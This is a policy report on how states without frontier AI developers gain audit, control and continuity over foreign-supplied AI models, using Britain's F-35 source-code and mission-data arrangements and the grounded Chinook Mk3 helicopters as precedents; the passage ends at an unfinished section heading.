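# How smaller states gain assurance over AI systems supplied by foreign vendors

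## What does a state give up when it buys software it cannot open?

Governments run tax offices, hospitals and warships on software that companies, often foreign ones, sell on terms that let the customer use it without seeing how it works inside. They now buy artificial intelligence in the same way. Most states that use the most capable AI models buy them from companies in the United States or China, and those countries' laws determine what the companies may sell and to whom. The buyer state uses a system that others developed and control. The vendor makes the system and sells or serves it, and the supplier state is the one whose law governs the vendor and can restrict its sales.

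In this report, a smaller state is one that hosts no developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. This definition has little to do with population or wealth, and it covers nearly every state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, in which the top fifty models all come from the United States and China. The same two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

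Britain therefore counts as a smaller state. DeepMind began in London, but it belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company, and Woodward and Rogoyski class its best models as American products. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer in Bristol that anchors Britain's public computing, draws roughly 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Japan counts too, although it and the United Arab Emirates together account for over two-thirds of the disclosed investment in national AI programmes. France is a harder case because it has Mistral, which *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes as a European alternative to the American companies, but no French model is among those fifty. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone.

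### Source code and the compiled program

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C or Ada that a trained person can read. It contains names for the quantities involved and, if the programmers were careful, comments explaining why each step is there. A processor cannot run this text, so a program called a compiler first translates it into machine code, long strings of numbers that stand for very small operations. The customer normally receives only the machine code.

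Suppose a radar program contains an instruction to raise an alarm if a target's speed exceeds 300, with a comment explaining that the threshold is there to exclude civilian helicopters. The compiled program fetches the number at a certain address, compares it with 300, and jumps to another address if it is larger. It behaves as the programmer intended, but it no longer contains the words "target", "speed" and "alarm" or the reason for the 300.

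Nobody can recover a program's source code by running the compiler backwards. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call compilation an "inherently destructive, one-way transformation". Many different source programs can produce the same machine code, so an analyst cannot tell from the machine code which one the programmers wrote. Tools called decompilers rebuild something like source code from the compiled program. Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026) reviewed 405 studies of these tools in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* and concluded that they do not generally recover the original. They use the information that survived compilation to reconstruct a program that should behave the same way. The result is unpleasant to read, with typical features such as the placeholder type "undefined4" and the made-up name "uVar1" (*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, 2026).

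AI tools have improved on this somewhat. Kohli and colleagues compiled 500 C functions (small self-contained pieces of program) in 90 different ways each and ran AI-assisted decompilers on the 45,000 results. On one family of small embedded chips, the best tool's output compiled and passed the original's tests 41 per cent of the time. A smaller trial covered other languages, including Ada, which has long been used in military and aviation software. The tools recovered working Ada for 1 per cent of the samples and a working C equivalent for 13 per cent. That trial used mid-sized models, and larger models did better than smaller ones in the same study, so a frontier model would probably score higher. But these were single functions, and a real system contains many thousands that have to work together.

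A buyer can run a compiled program, measure it and, with effort, find some of its flaws. But without the source code, the buyer cannot in practice understand the whole program, or change one part with any confidence that the rest will still work. This is why source code became a point of dispute between Washington and the allies buying the F-35 fighter.

### Why a frontier model is harder still

The vendor of ordinary software keeps the source code, which explains how the software works. Neither the vendor nor the buyer of a frontier model has such a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, explains that these models learn to do tasks from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions". A model consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm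 adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Once training ends, the weights make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

An inspector could read every line of the source code used to train and run a model and still not learn what the model will advise a customs officer to do, because that depends on its weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey years of research on interpreting weights. They report real progress in picking out features and mechanisms inside models, but still write that "we do not understand how they work" and find current methods hard to scale to frontier models.

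*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, reports that frontier models can read very small networks. Shown the raw weights of four networks that play simple video games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra named the right game in all twelve attempts. Two models also translated a network of 20,486 weights back into a readable program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations tested. But that network was unusual because Astra had composed it directly, as a set of switches, and left all but 815 of the weights at zero, whereas ordinary training fills in nearly all of them. When the team trained its own networks on three new games, Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. The team calls auditing from weights alone "possible but shallow",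 and Kimi K3 has over a hundred million times as many weights as the translated network.

One advantage of weights over machine code is that the buyer can alter them more easily. Altering a compiled program is slow, expert work, but anyone who holds a model's weights can shift its behaviour fairly easily by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. This doesn't require understanding the numbers. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of adapting an open model to a national language at single-digit millions of dollars. But whoever makes the change cannot read its full effects in the weights either, and has to test the model again to find them.

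Users also don't usually interact with the model alone. Vendors begin every conversation with standing instructions that tell the model what role to take and what to avoid. Many add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, launched two products on the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which its technical documentation calls "two configurations" (Anthropic 2026). Fable, the general product, had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one of these triggered, a less capable model answered instead and the user received a notice. Mythos, available only to approved partners, ran with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic expected the classifiers to trigger in fewer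 than 5 per cent of sessions, acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests, and planned to keep adjusting them after launch.

Two customers can therefore pay for the same weights and receive different systems, and a customer's system in July can differ from the one it tested in June even if the weights have not changed. Updates to the model itself cause further changes. Singh and Sengupta argue that a state never finishes acquiring control over a model, because each round of retraining or new link to an outside service can shift the model's behaviour away from what the state approved.

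### Four ways to receive a model

How much of this a buyer can influence depends heavily on how the model is supplied. The most common form is hosted access, in which the weights stay on servers that the vendor controls and the customer sends requests over a network. Hosted access is quick to set up and needs no special hardware, but every question an official types leaves the government's own systems. Anthropic set, and later relaxed, the data retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It at first required 30-day retention of all traffic so that it could detect misuse, including traffic from customers who reached the models through other companies' platforms. It promised not to train new models on the data and to log all human access to it. Customers objected, and by September the company had introduced a system meant to give them the same privacy as if it kept nothing, according to Constellation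 Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

A local cloud region addresses part of this worry. A foreign cloud company serves the model from data centres inside the buyer's country, so the data need not cross the border. However, Singh and Sengupta warn that a law keeping data in the country does not by itself stop a foreign firm from accessing and managing it. Local hosting also does little to keep the service available. In the June 2026 cut-off, customers who used Anthropic's two models through the big cloud platforms lost access along with everyone else because, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the legal duty fell on the models' maker.

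In a disconnected installation, the vendor puts a copy of the model on machines at the buyer's premises, with no link to outside networks. Nobody abroad can see the requests or switch the machines off. The buyer still depends on the vendor through the contract and maintenance, because the licence may run out and improvements come only when the vendor supplies them. A vendor that fears theft also has good reason to encrypt the weights or tie them to particular hardware. Some arrangements give the buyer more. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, described a product from the software company Palantir and the chipmaker Nvidia that runs open-weight models for American agencies in closed-off environments and lets the agencies own the resulting weights.

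An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download and run. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* places such models between closed models and fully open-source ones, whose developers also disclose their training data and code. The risk of using a vendor's model can depend on how it is supplied. A German data protection authority found in 2025 that the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek unlawfully sent users' data to China, as the Atlantic Council recounts, but a ministry that runs DeepSeek's published weights on its own isolated machines sends no data out. Open weights also create safety risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that users can trivially disable outside filters and tamper with the model as they please. Running the weights can also require a lot of hardware.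 Moonshot recommends at least sixty-four specialised chips working together to run Kimi K3.

The table gives the usual position under each form, which a particular contract may alter.

| Form of supply | Who holds the weights | Who can change the model | Who can stop it | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The vendor | The vendor, at any time | The vendor, or the supplier state by an order to the vendor | The vendor, within its own retention rules |
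| Cloud region on the buyer's soil | The vendor or a foreign cloud company, on machines inside the border | The vendor | The vendor, the cloud company or the supplier state | The buyer, and possibly the foreign operator |
| Disconnected installation | The buyer has the machines; the vendor may keep the copy locked | The vendor, through updates that the buyer chooses to install | Nobody at a distance; the vendor can withhold renewals and updates | The buyer |
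| Open weights | The buyer, and anyone else who downloads them | The buyer | Nobody outside, while the buyer has chips and power | The buyer |

### Audit, constrain, keep operating

In any of these arrangements, a state wants assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence the buyer can check, that a system will do what it should and stay available. A vendor's promise, even a sincere one, is not enough because the buyer cannot check it. A state can lack assurance in different ways, so it helps to ask three separate questions about every purchase.

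The buyer can audit the system only if its own people, or outsiders it trusts, can gather evidence of how the system behaves in conditions close to real use. To constrain the system, the buyer needs effective limits on what it may do and for whom, and the power to refuse a change. To keep operating it, the buyer must be able to run the system, with the repairs and updates it needs, after the vendor goes bankrupt or obeys an order from its government to stop.

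In a hypothetical case, an island state's customs service uses a hosted model to pick out suspicious cargo declarations. The contract permits testing, so in February the inspectors run a respectable audit. They give the model 10,000 old declarations whose outcomes they know, and it agrees with experienced officers on 9,700. In March the vendor tightens a classifier for dangerous chemicals, and declarations for fertiliser and swimming-pool chlorine start going to a weaker model that misses more. The service never agreed to this change and cannot reverse it, and its audit no longer describes the system it is using. In May the vendor's government suspends exports, and the screening stops the same afternoon.

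The island then downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines. Nobody abroad can halt this model, and the service sets its own filters. But it has two engineers, no record of the developer's training data, and no money left for another trial of 10,000 declarations. The service can constrain the new system and keep it running, but it knows less about its behavior than it knew about the old system's in February.

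## What did allies get when they asked for weapons source code?

Unlike the customs service in that example, Britain had several sources of leverage when it asked the United States for the source code of the F-35, but it did not get the code. The F-35, also known as the Joint Strike Fighter, is a stealth fighter built by the American company Lockheed Martin. In 2001 Britain put $2 billion into developing the aircraft, which made it the only foreign partner in the programme's top tier. The money bought 25 per cent of the votes on design and development, according to *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025), a study by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. British companies also make at least 15 per cent of each aircraft by value, although Britain is buying less than 5 per cent of the total production.

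### The quarrel over the F-35

A fighter stays in service for decades, and its owner eventually wants to fit a missile that the designers never planned for. On the F-35, that requires changing software. Teal Group's *U.S. to Withhold F-35 Fighter Software Code* quotes Joel Johnson, an analyst at an aerospace consultancy, who called the source code "kind of the holy grail" because it controls weapons integration, the radar and the way the aircraft flies. British officers also worried about delays. The Washington Times (2006) reported that under American export rules, almost any request involving American technology could take 20 days or more to approve, which may be too long for a squadron at war.

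*US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010), by a group at Cranfield University, describes the dispute from the British side. In 2004 Britain's defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, raised the matter in a letter to his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, citing a 2002 outline agreement on defence technology. A year later the House of Commons Defence Committee insisted that Britain be able to maintain and upgrade the aircraft independently. The committee doubted that Britain should stay in the programme if the Americans would not give assurances on this.

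In March 2006 Paul Drayson, Britain's minister for defence procurement, said in Washington that without the technology transfer "we will not be able to purchase these aircraft". He said he had a "Plan B" but declined to describe it. Observers guessed that it was a naval version of the Typhoon, a European fighter, or the French Rafale. The threat was only partly believable. Britain was planning two aircraft carriers around the version of the F-35 that takes off from a short deck and lands vertically, and losing it could have meant redesigning the ships, for instance to add catapults. Britain had also spent £560 million on the programme by the end of that month, according to FlightGlobal. But other partners were threatening to leave too, which gave Washington a reason to settle.

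In May, President George Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair agreed in a joint statement, quoted by FlightGlobal, that Britain would have the "ability to successfully operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" the F-35 and would retain "operational sovereignty" over it. Operational sovereignty means, roughly, that a buyer can run, repair and improve a system without asking the supplier's permission each time. The two countries' procurement chiefs signed a statement of principles in July. Classified annexes with the procedures for particular technologies were to follow by November, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* (2009).

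In December the Defence Committee, still uneasy, advised the ministry to move most of its money and effort to Plan B if the assurances did not arrive by the end of the year. On 12 December Drayson signed a memorandum of understanding covering production, support and further development, and announced that he had received "the necessary assurances" that day (FlightGlobal).

Only part of those assurances was public. The Engineer's *Sovereignty assured* printed the Ministry of Defence's definition of operational sovereignty that week. It covered fitting the aircraft into Britain's forces, operating, maintaining, repairing and upgrading it, and certifying it as safe to fly. Source code appears neither in that definition nor in the sentence from Bush and Blair. Both are promises about what Britain would be able to do. The questions of who would write an upgrade and how long Britain might wait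 for it were left to the annexes, which are secret.

Some limits were visible at the time. FlightGlobal expected Lockheed to still need an American export licence for any technology it transferred, though a deal between governments should guarantee approval. On the day Britain announced its sovereignty over the aircraft, it also agreed to support it jointly with the other partners. The memorandum pooled their buying power in a common support arrangement, as 4NI's *UK signs up for next phase of Joint Strike Fighter programme* (2006) reported.

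In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the F-35 programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would receive the jet's source code. "That includes everybody," he said. Instead, the United States would set up a reprogramming facility, probably at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, to change the software and send new versions to every country flying the jet. At the time, the software ran to 8 million lines, according to The Aviationist's *F-35 JSF not an open source platform* (2009).

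Defense Industry Daily wrote of reports that Washington was backtracking, and Moore and colleagues treat the announcement as reopening a dispute that the two leaders had settled. But the British government's reaction was mild. The ministry replied that it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident of receiving what operational sovereignty would require later. Schreiber thought that nobody was completely happy but "everybody's satisfied and understands". These responses suggest that Britain had already accepted something short of the code in 2006, and that Schreiber made public a limit the officials knew about. The Defence Committee still saw outstanding problems with technology transfer in 2010, which is some evidence against this reading. Nobody outside the two governments can settle the point without the annexes.

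By then, Britain was badly placed to leave the Joint Strike Fighter programme because it wanted the US Senate to approve a treaty that would ease defence trade between the two countries well beyond this aircraft. A congressional source quoted in *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) warned that accepting the treaty and then rejecting the fighter would appear to jeopardise the special relationship.

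### What Britain can do with the aircraft now

Ministers maintain that Britain needs nobody's permission to use its F-35s. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, said this in the House of Lords when asked about a supposed "kill switch", the UK Defence Journal reported. The Ministry of Defence calls this freedom of action, the ability to use the aircraft when and where Britain chooses, and decided that it required five facilities. The costs and dates below come from the National Audit Office.

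| Facility | Purpose | Location | Cost | Status in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Training Centre | Simulators and classrooms for pilots and engineers, including training for missions specific to Britain | RAF Marham, Norfolk | £81 million | Working |
| Maintenance hangar | Repairs, modifications and work on the stealth coating | RAF Marham | £94 million | Working |
| Reprogramming laboratory, shared with Australia and Canada | Mission data, the files that tell the aircraft what threats it may meet | Eglin Air Force Base, Florida | £51 million | Working |
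| Lightning Operations Centre | Managing operations and links with the global programme | RAF Marham | £29 million | Working |
| Aircraft Signature Assessment Facility | Checking that each aircraft is still stealthy | Not built | £151 million (budget) | Delayed to the 2030s |

The four working facilities cost about £255 million. This part of Britain's independence was fairly cheap compared with the £11 billion or more it has spent on the F-35. One of the four, the laboratory that produces the mission data, is on an American base.

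Britain lacks the facility because of its own decision, not because the United States refused anything. In 2021 the ministry stopped construction for three years to save £82 million, although this would cost more in the long run. It now plans to send two aircraft a year to a similar site in Italy. The National Audit Office considers this too few aircraft, and too dependent on others, to give Britain the freedom of action it wants.

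Britain's missiles are a more complicated case. The ministry originally wanted its F-35s to carry two weapons developed in Britain, the air-to-ground Spear 3 and the air-to-air Meteor, by December 2024. It now expects both to be in full service in the early 2030s. Until Spear 3 arrives, British F-35s have no weapon for attacking ground targets from a safe distance. The National Audit Office blames poor work by suppliers, contracts that failed to put delivery first, and the low priority that the global programme gave to Meteor. Molinelli (2025), in *The NAO exposes the problems of the UK F-35 Lightning Force*, adds that the programme office has not offered enough test flights for Meteor because it is using the specially instrumented jets for other delayed upgrades. Source code would not have supplied the test aircraft or made the suppliers of Spear 3 work faster. But a buyer that cannot integrate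 a missile itself has to wait for the programme to do it, and Britain has little say over the order of that work. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that 38 of the programme office's roughly 2,000 staff are British.

The same office runs the supply of spare parts. Between October 2024 and January 2025, British aircraft were unavailable for lack of parts at a rate more than two-thirds above the programme's target. Britain's shortage of engineers reduced availability even more over the same months. The basic software is also American. According to the UK Defence Journal, Britain can choose when to install an upgrade but does not produce the full software, and without American support the fleet could keep flying for a time, though its readiness would decline.

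### Who got a better deal?

Israel got some access, although it was also refused at first. *Information Warfare* (StrategyPage, 2009) recalls that Israel, like Britain, had threatened to back out of buying the F-35 unless it could have the code to make its own modifications. The 2009 ban explicitly covered Israel. Yet Lockheed opened up some of the aircraft's closed components for Israel "within reason", according to *Access denied?* (Hunt, 2025), an analysis for the defence publisher Shephard. Hunt attributes this partly to politics, since Israel is "always an exception in US eyes" and no other buyer expects the same favour. But Israel also has a long record of putting its own sensors, control systems and weapons into other countries' aircraft, so it would have known how to use the access.

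India got a comparable concession from France. Dassault, the maker of the Rafale, let India replace standard French parts with Israeli equipment, and Hunt counts this flexibility among the reasons for the aircraft's export success. India buys aircraft from all the major exporting countries, so it could have gone elsewhere if France had refused. These cases don't show that Israel or India received a complete set of source code. Both won permission to change particular parts, which may be most of what an air force needs.

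Italy and Japan bargained for and got final assembly plants for the F-35. Each can in theory build its own aircraft from standard parts, but neither has deep access to the core systems or software. Japan reportedly now regrets its plant because it is unprofitable, while Italy seems pleased with its own. Even BAE Systems, a British company and the programme's largest foreign equipment supplier, knows how its parts plug into the aircraft but, according to Hunt, "does not know what goes on behind the panel".

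These buyers were at least able to get the aircraft. Japan, Israel and Australia also showed interest in the F-22, an earlier American stealth fighter, but the United States would not export it in any form.

### Eight helicopters that nobody could certify

The F-35 dispute was about what Britain might one day be unable to do. An earlier purchase, of Chinook transport helicopters from the American company Boeing, had already shown what problems a lack of access could cause. The Ministry of Defence ordered fourteen in 1995. Six were standard models and flew satisfactorily. The other eight, called the Mk3, were for special forces, and the ministry soon found that the equipment it had specified would not fit into the existing cockpit. A fully digital cockpit like the one the Dutch air force had ordered would have exceeded the British budget, so the ministry chose a mixture of digital and traditional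 instruments that no other Chinook used and that depended on software to work.

British airworthiness standards required evidence about the software in the Chinook Mk3 helicopters that Britain bought from Boeing. But the contract did not require anyone to analyse the code and its documentation against those standards, The Independent reported, citing the National Audit Office's findings. Boeing delivered the helicopters in 2001. When the British later sought access to the software, Boeing refused, as it was entitled to do, according to Army Technology. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence: Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* (2008) confirms that the company had met its contractual obligations.

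The Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) found that, without the source code, the Ministry of Defence could not show that its eight helicopters were safe to fly. They may have been sound, but the ministry had no accepted way to tell. It therefore kept them in storage, apart from limited trials in clear weather and above 500 feet. Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004) reports that Edward Leigh, the committee's chairman, had criticised the purchase.

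The eight helicopters had cost £259 million. In 2004 the National Audit Office expected that making them usable would cost another £127 million and take until 2007, nine years later than planned. The ministry worked on a technical solution, known as Fix to Field, but abandoned it in March 2007 because British forces in Afghanistan needed helicopters quickly. It decided instead to convert the Mk3s to something close to the ordinary version. Nobody had asked Boeing what this would cost or how long it would take, and the estimate rose by 70 per cent. The total came to about £422 million, or more than £52 million each. The helicopters were still in their hangars when the committee reported, eight years after delivery.

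The missing code caused only part of the delay, and slow decisions also added to it. The National Audit Office thought that a quicker Fix to Field would have made the conversion unnecessary. FlightGlobal quotes its view that the abandoned plan was "technically mature, and affordable", though it would have cost £85 million more. The delay left troops in Afghanistan with fewer helicopters, and they made more dangerous journeys by road. Special forces used ordinary Chinooks with an added night-flying package that made them harder to fly.

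Britain's Boeing helicopters stayed on the ground because the ministry could not audit them to the standard its own rules required. Britain owned them outright, and no one had switched anything off. Boeing was a friendly supplier in an allied country, and neither it nor Washington wanted the helicopters grounded. Whether a state can audit an AI model it does not own therefore matters in practice, even if it trusts the vendor completely.

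### The Pentagon's own trouble with Lockheed

A promise from Washington does not always settle the matter for an ally, because the American government may not have full rights to use the code itself. Lockheed and the Pentagon, for example, have disputed for years how much of the F-35's software the government may use, and on what terms.

If the US government and a contractor both pay to develop software, the government receives "government purpose rights", which let it use the technical data for its own needs without owning the software. A Pentagon agency decided that the US Navy held such rights in certain F-35 software. Lockheed appealed in October 2019, and nearly four years later the case was still before the board that hears disputes over military contracts, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Data Rights Case Continues On Issue of ‘Developed’ Software*. The dispute was over what counts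 as "developed" software, and therefore over who had paid to develop it.

A related dispute delayed testing of the F-35. The Pentagon needed a computer model called "F-35-in-a-Box" for a simulator in which it would test the fighter. Lieutenant General Eric Fick, who ran the programme, said in November 2019 that a disagreement over the rights to nine algorithms had delayed the work, as Host (2019) reported for the defence publisher Jane's. Aviation Week's *Lockheed And Pentagon Joust Over Lucrative F-35 Data Rights* attributed a two-and-a-half-year delay in a key testing system to the legal dispute. The United States had to finish the tests before it could decide on full-rate production.

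The American government had ordered about four-fifths of all F-35s, and Lockheed was subject to its laws. If it still could not get nine algorithms promptly, a foreign buyer relying on American goodwill should ask whether the government can deliver. Bush could commit his administration to approving a licence for Britain, but it's less clear that he could commit Lockheed to handing over property the company believed it owned.

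### Why suppliers refuse

American officials and defence writers most often cite secrecy as the reason for withholding source code. A hostile state with the F-35's source code could learn the aircraft's strengths and weaknesses, and Hunt notes that Russia and China would very much like a copy. The Americans worried less about the British government than about who else might get the code through it. The observer quoted in *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* worried about nationals of other European countries working for the British, and thought that sharing the code would turn Britain's aircraft into a "Trojan Horse".

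This worry had some basis. In 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general found that advanced F-35 technology "may have been compromised" through unauthorised access at BAE sites and in the company's computers. But the inspector general mainly criticised the Pentagon, which had not always used sufficient controls, and the recommendation concerning BAE was that an American agency should collect and keep the company's security audits. These findings support supervising partners better at least as much as they support excluding them. Moore and colleagues also cite an argument that closer cooperation can reduce leaks, since each side learns what the other considers sensitive and protects it properly.

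The commercial motive is harder to document, because few companies will admit that they are protecting future sales. Whoever controls the software can charge for upgrades and decide which products will work with the aircraft. When Schreiber announced the reprogramming facility, Defense Industry Daily pointed out that nobody had explained whether Lockheed could delay or block an upgrade that would help a competitor's weapon. The British insisted that they wanted the technology to keep their equipment useful, not to give British industry an advantage, but Lockheed had no easy way to check that. A company that hands over its source code can't take the knowledge back if the customer later becomes a rival, and Britain, Italy and Japan are now developing their own fighter.

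There is also a good engineering reason to keep one common version. If eight partners each changed the flight software to suit a national missile, Lockheed would have to repair a fault in eight different programs, and a correction that worked in seven might disrupt the radar in the eighth. The partners also want their aircraft to work together and share the same support. When one facility makes all the changes, everybody receives the same tested release. However, each national request then competes with the needs of every other user, and the United States, as much the largest customer, has by far the most influence over which changes come first.

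### What the better bargains had in common

How much Britain got depended heavily on when it asked. It obtained the joint statement and the annexes while the programme's leaders still wanted its signature. For the Chinook, it asked for access after the contract was in force, when Boeing had no obligation to provide more. By 2009, with its carriers planned around the F-35 and a treaty awaiting Senate approval, Britain could do little except express confidence.

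A buyer also did better if it had a workable alternative. India could turn to other sellers, whereas Drayson's Plan B might have meant rebuilding two ships. Moore and colleagues cite 2009 research that found European governments and firms had begun to avoid American components subject to arms export controls, increasingly so where the alternative was nearly as good. Where the American part was much better, they had more reason to put up with the restrictions.

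Britain's $2 billion bought votes, jobs and a seat in the programme office, and it helped secure freedom of action. But what Britain could do with the aircraft depended on things like a hangar in Norfolk and a laboratory with its own staff. Israel had its own engineers, its own products ready to go into the aircraft, and a political standing in Washington that other allies cannot copy. The public record doesn't show which of these mattered more.

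Allies have been offered full access only as partners in building the aircraft from the start. At a conference in May 2025, speakers from Britain, Italy and Japan said each country would be free to develop its own version of their next fighter and would have unrestricted access to its systems and software. The aircraft is not yet in service.

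## Who controls the updates and mission data of an exported weapon?

Britain, Italy and Japan fly the F-35 while they develop that fighter. How well the F-35 fights depends a good deal on its mission data file, which somebody has to keep rewriting. The file lists the radars, missiles and aircraft that an F-35 may meet and how to recognise each one. Bill Sweetman, an aviation writer quoted in The Aviationist's *The F-35 'Kill Switch'* (2025), calls it the aircraft's "electronic battle manual". The F-35 compares what its sensors pick up with the entries in the file, so it can identify a target while giving off few signals of its own. It also uses the file to plot the "blue line", the route through enemy defences on which it is hardest to detect.

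The aircraft's program reads this file as data, so a country can write one without seeing the program. Suppose an entry records that a certain radar sends 1,000 pulses a second and guides a long-range missile. If the radar's owner switches to 1,400 pulses, somebody has to notice the change, work out that it is the same radar and write a new entry, but the source code doesn't change. The United States has let some allies do much of this work themselves, though in Florida and under American security rules.

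### From a radar signal to a loaded aircraft

Producing mission data begins with collecting signals in flight. In February 2022, about a week before Russia invaded Ukraine, twelve American F-35s arrived at Spangdahlem in Germany. For almost three months they collected signals along NATO's eastern edge. According to Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023), they never crossed the border, but they located missile sites in Ukraine and in Kaliningrad, the Russian province between Poland and Lithuania. British F-35s can collect signals in the same way wherever ministers send them, and British rules govern this collection.

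Britain produces its F-35 mission data files at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, in a laboratory it shares with Australia and Canada. The laboratory is now a military unit, No. 80 Squadron, whose staff write and test the files for all three countries, according to Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership*. American security rules apply in the building and reserve certain jobs for US citizens.

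To test a file, technicians connect real F-35 electronics to generators that imitate enemy radars, and check whether the system identifies each one correctly. In 2017 the Americans' own reprogramming laboratory needed an estimated 12 to 15 months to produce a fully verified set of files for a new version of the aircraft's software, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a review by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. The laboratory also had too few signal generators to imitate a modern defence, with many missile batteries, fighters and radars transmitting at once. The Pentagon had budgeted $45 million for upgrades in 2014 and 2015, but the F-35 programme office failed to place the contracts.

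The finished file reaches the squadron through the F-35's logistics network, and ground crew load it before a flight. For a British aircraft this happens at RAF Marham or aboard a carrier, but the US government owns the network. After landing, the crew use the same network to download what the sensors recorded. The pilots review their recordings and report how well the file performed, and analysts search the data for anything the file missed. Their findings go into the next version.

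An F-35 with an old file still flies, and the pilot may notice nothing wrong until the aircraft fails to recognise something. This happened to the Americans at Spangdahlem. Colonel Craig Andrle, the wing's commander, told Defense News that intelligence had placed an SA-20, a Russian-made anti-aircraft missile system, at a known spot, but the jet flagged it only as an unknown object. Andrle thought the SA-20 might be using a war reserve mode, a way of transmitting that a military holds back in peacetime so that nobody can record it. Troops updated the data and reloaded it, and NATO aircraft could then identify and locate the system. They seem to have done this during the deployment, much faster than a laboratory can build a complete new set of files. But a pilot who flew before the reload could have followed a blue line that took no account of the battery.

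### Who works in the laboratories

At least eleven countries pay for this work through the F-35 Partner Support Complex, a civilian-led US Air Force unit with three laboratories that opened at Eglin in May 2016. Its foreign users cover all its costs, according to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*, so they presumably pay for the American staff as well.

| Laboratory | Countries it serves | Staff from those countries | American staff |
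|---|---|---|---|
| Australia–Canada–UK, now No. 80 Squadron | Britain, Australia and Canada | 40 British, 20 Australian | 30 |
| Norway–Italy | Norway and Italy | 8 Italian, 7 Norwegian | 35 |
| XRL | All other users, among them Denmark, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Poland and Belgium | None listed | 40 |

The figures include no Canadians, who arrived recently. Canada's entry brought Britain a $45 million rebate in 2024, which recovers a good part of the laboratory's cost, put at £51 million by the National Audit Office.

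Britain and Australia supply two-thirds of the staff of their shared laboratory, while Norway and Italy supply less than a third of the staff of theirs. Italy's air force did not produce its first mission data file for its own fleet until 2022. Countries in the last group have no staff of their own listed, so a Danish squadron that wants a new entry in its file before a deployment has to ask a team of 40 Americans who also work for Japan, Poland and several other countries.

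Britain originally asked for its own reprogramming laboratory and renewed the request in 2006, but the United States finally refused in 2009, according to a post by Sweetman that appears in TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. The shared laboratory remains in an American chain of command. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *350th Spectrum Warfare Group* places both No. 80 Squadron and the Norway–Italy laboratory under the Partner Support Complex, which reports to a US Air Force group. Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, speaking as head of the RAF, said that the F-35's fighting capability in Europe and the Indo-Pacific depended on the skill of the squadron's specialists.

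### The rule against independent testing

When the F-35 Partner Support Complex opened, all F-35 testing had to go through the American facility, as Farr wrote in *53 WG activates F-35 Partner Support Complex*. The complex has since added room for its foreign users, but the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing says the countries it supports still "are not allowed to conduct independent test operations" outside the continental United States. The wing attributes this to US policy and says the accompanying security rules protect critical American technology.

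The wing's website still stated the rule in late December 2025, which is good but not conclusive evidence that it was still in force. The same text uses the shared laboratory's old name, so it may not have been revised for some time. The rule has at least one exception in practice. The wing lists Israel among the countries it covers, but Israel negotiated unusual freedom to modify its jets and has its own test aircraft.

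Allies have taken part in testing the F-35, but with limits on their independence. The RAF's 17 Squadron has tested the jet from Edwards Air Force Base in California since 2014. Britain, Australia and the Netherlands agreed the terms of its first operational tests with the United States in the *F-35 IOT&E MOU*. American disclosure law governed which activities their people could join. Each country could write its own report to support its decisions on buying and fielding the jet. It could also run national tests outside the common plan if they did not interfere with the programme and the director of the combined test team approved. The agreement left all later testing to separate arrangements. British and Australian members still serve on the team that tests new software.

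This limits what a buyer can audit. A mission data file may pass in the laboratory and fail against a real defence, and the laboratories have had known weaknesses. In 2020 DOT&E found that the American laboratory still lacked the equipment to test mission data under realistic stress. The programme office had also cut funding for flight tests of new data, leaving only laboratory tests, which DOT&E considered inadequate. If the RAF had similar doubts about a British file, it would need time on an American range or American consent to settle them, because the rule as worded would prevent it from running its own trials over a range in Britain.

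### What the logistics network sends back

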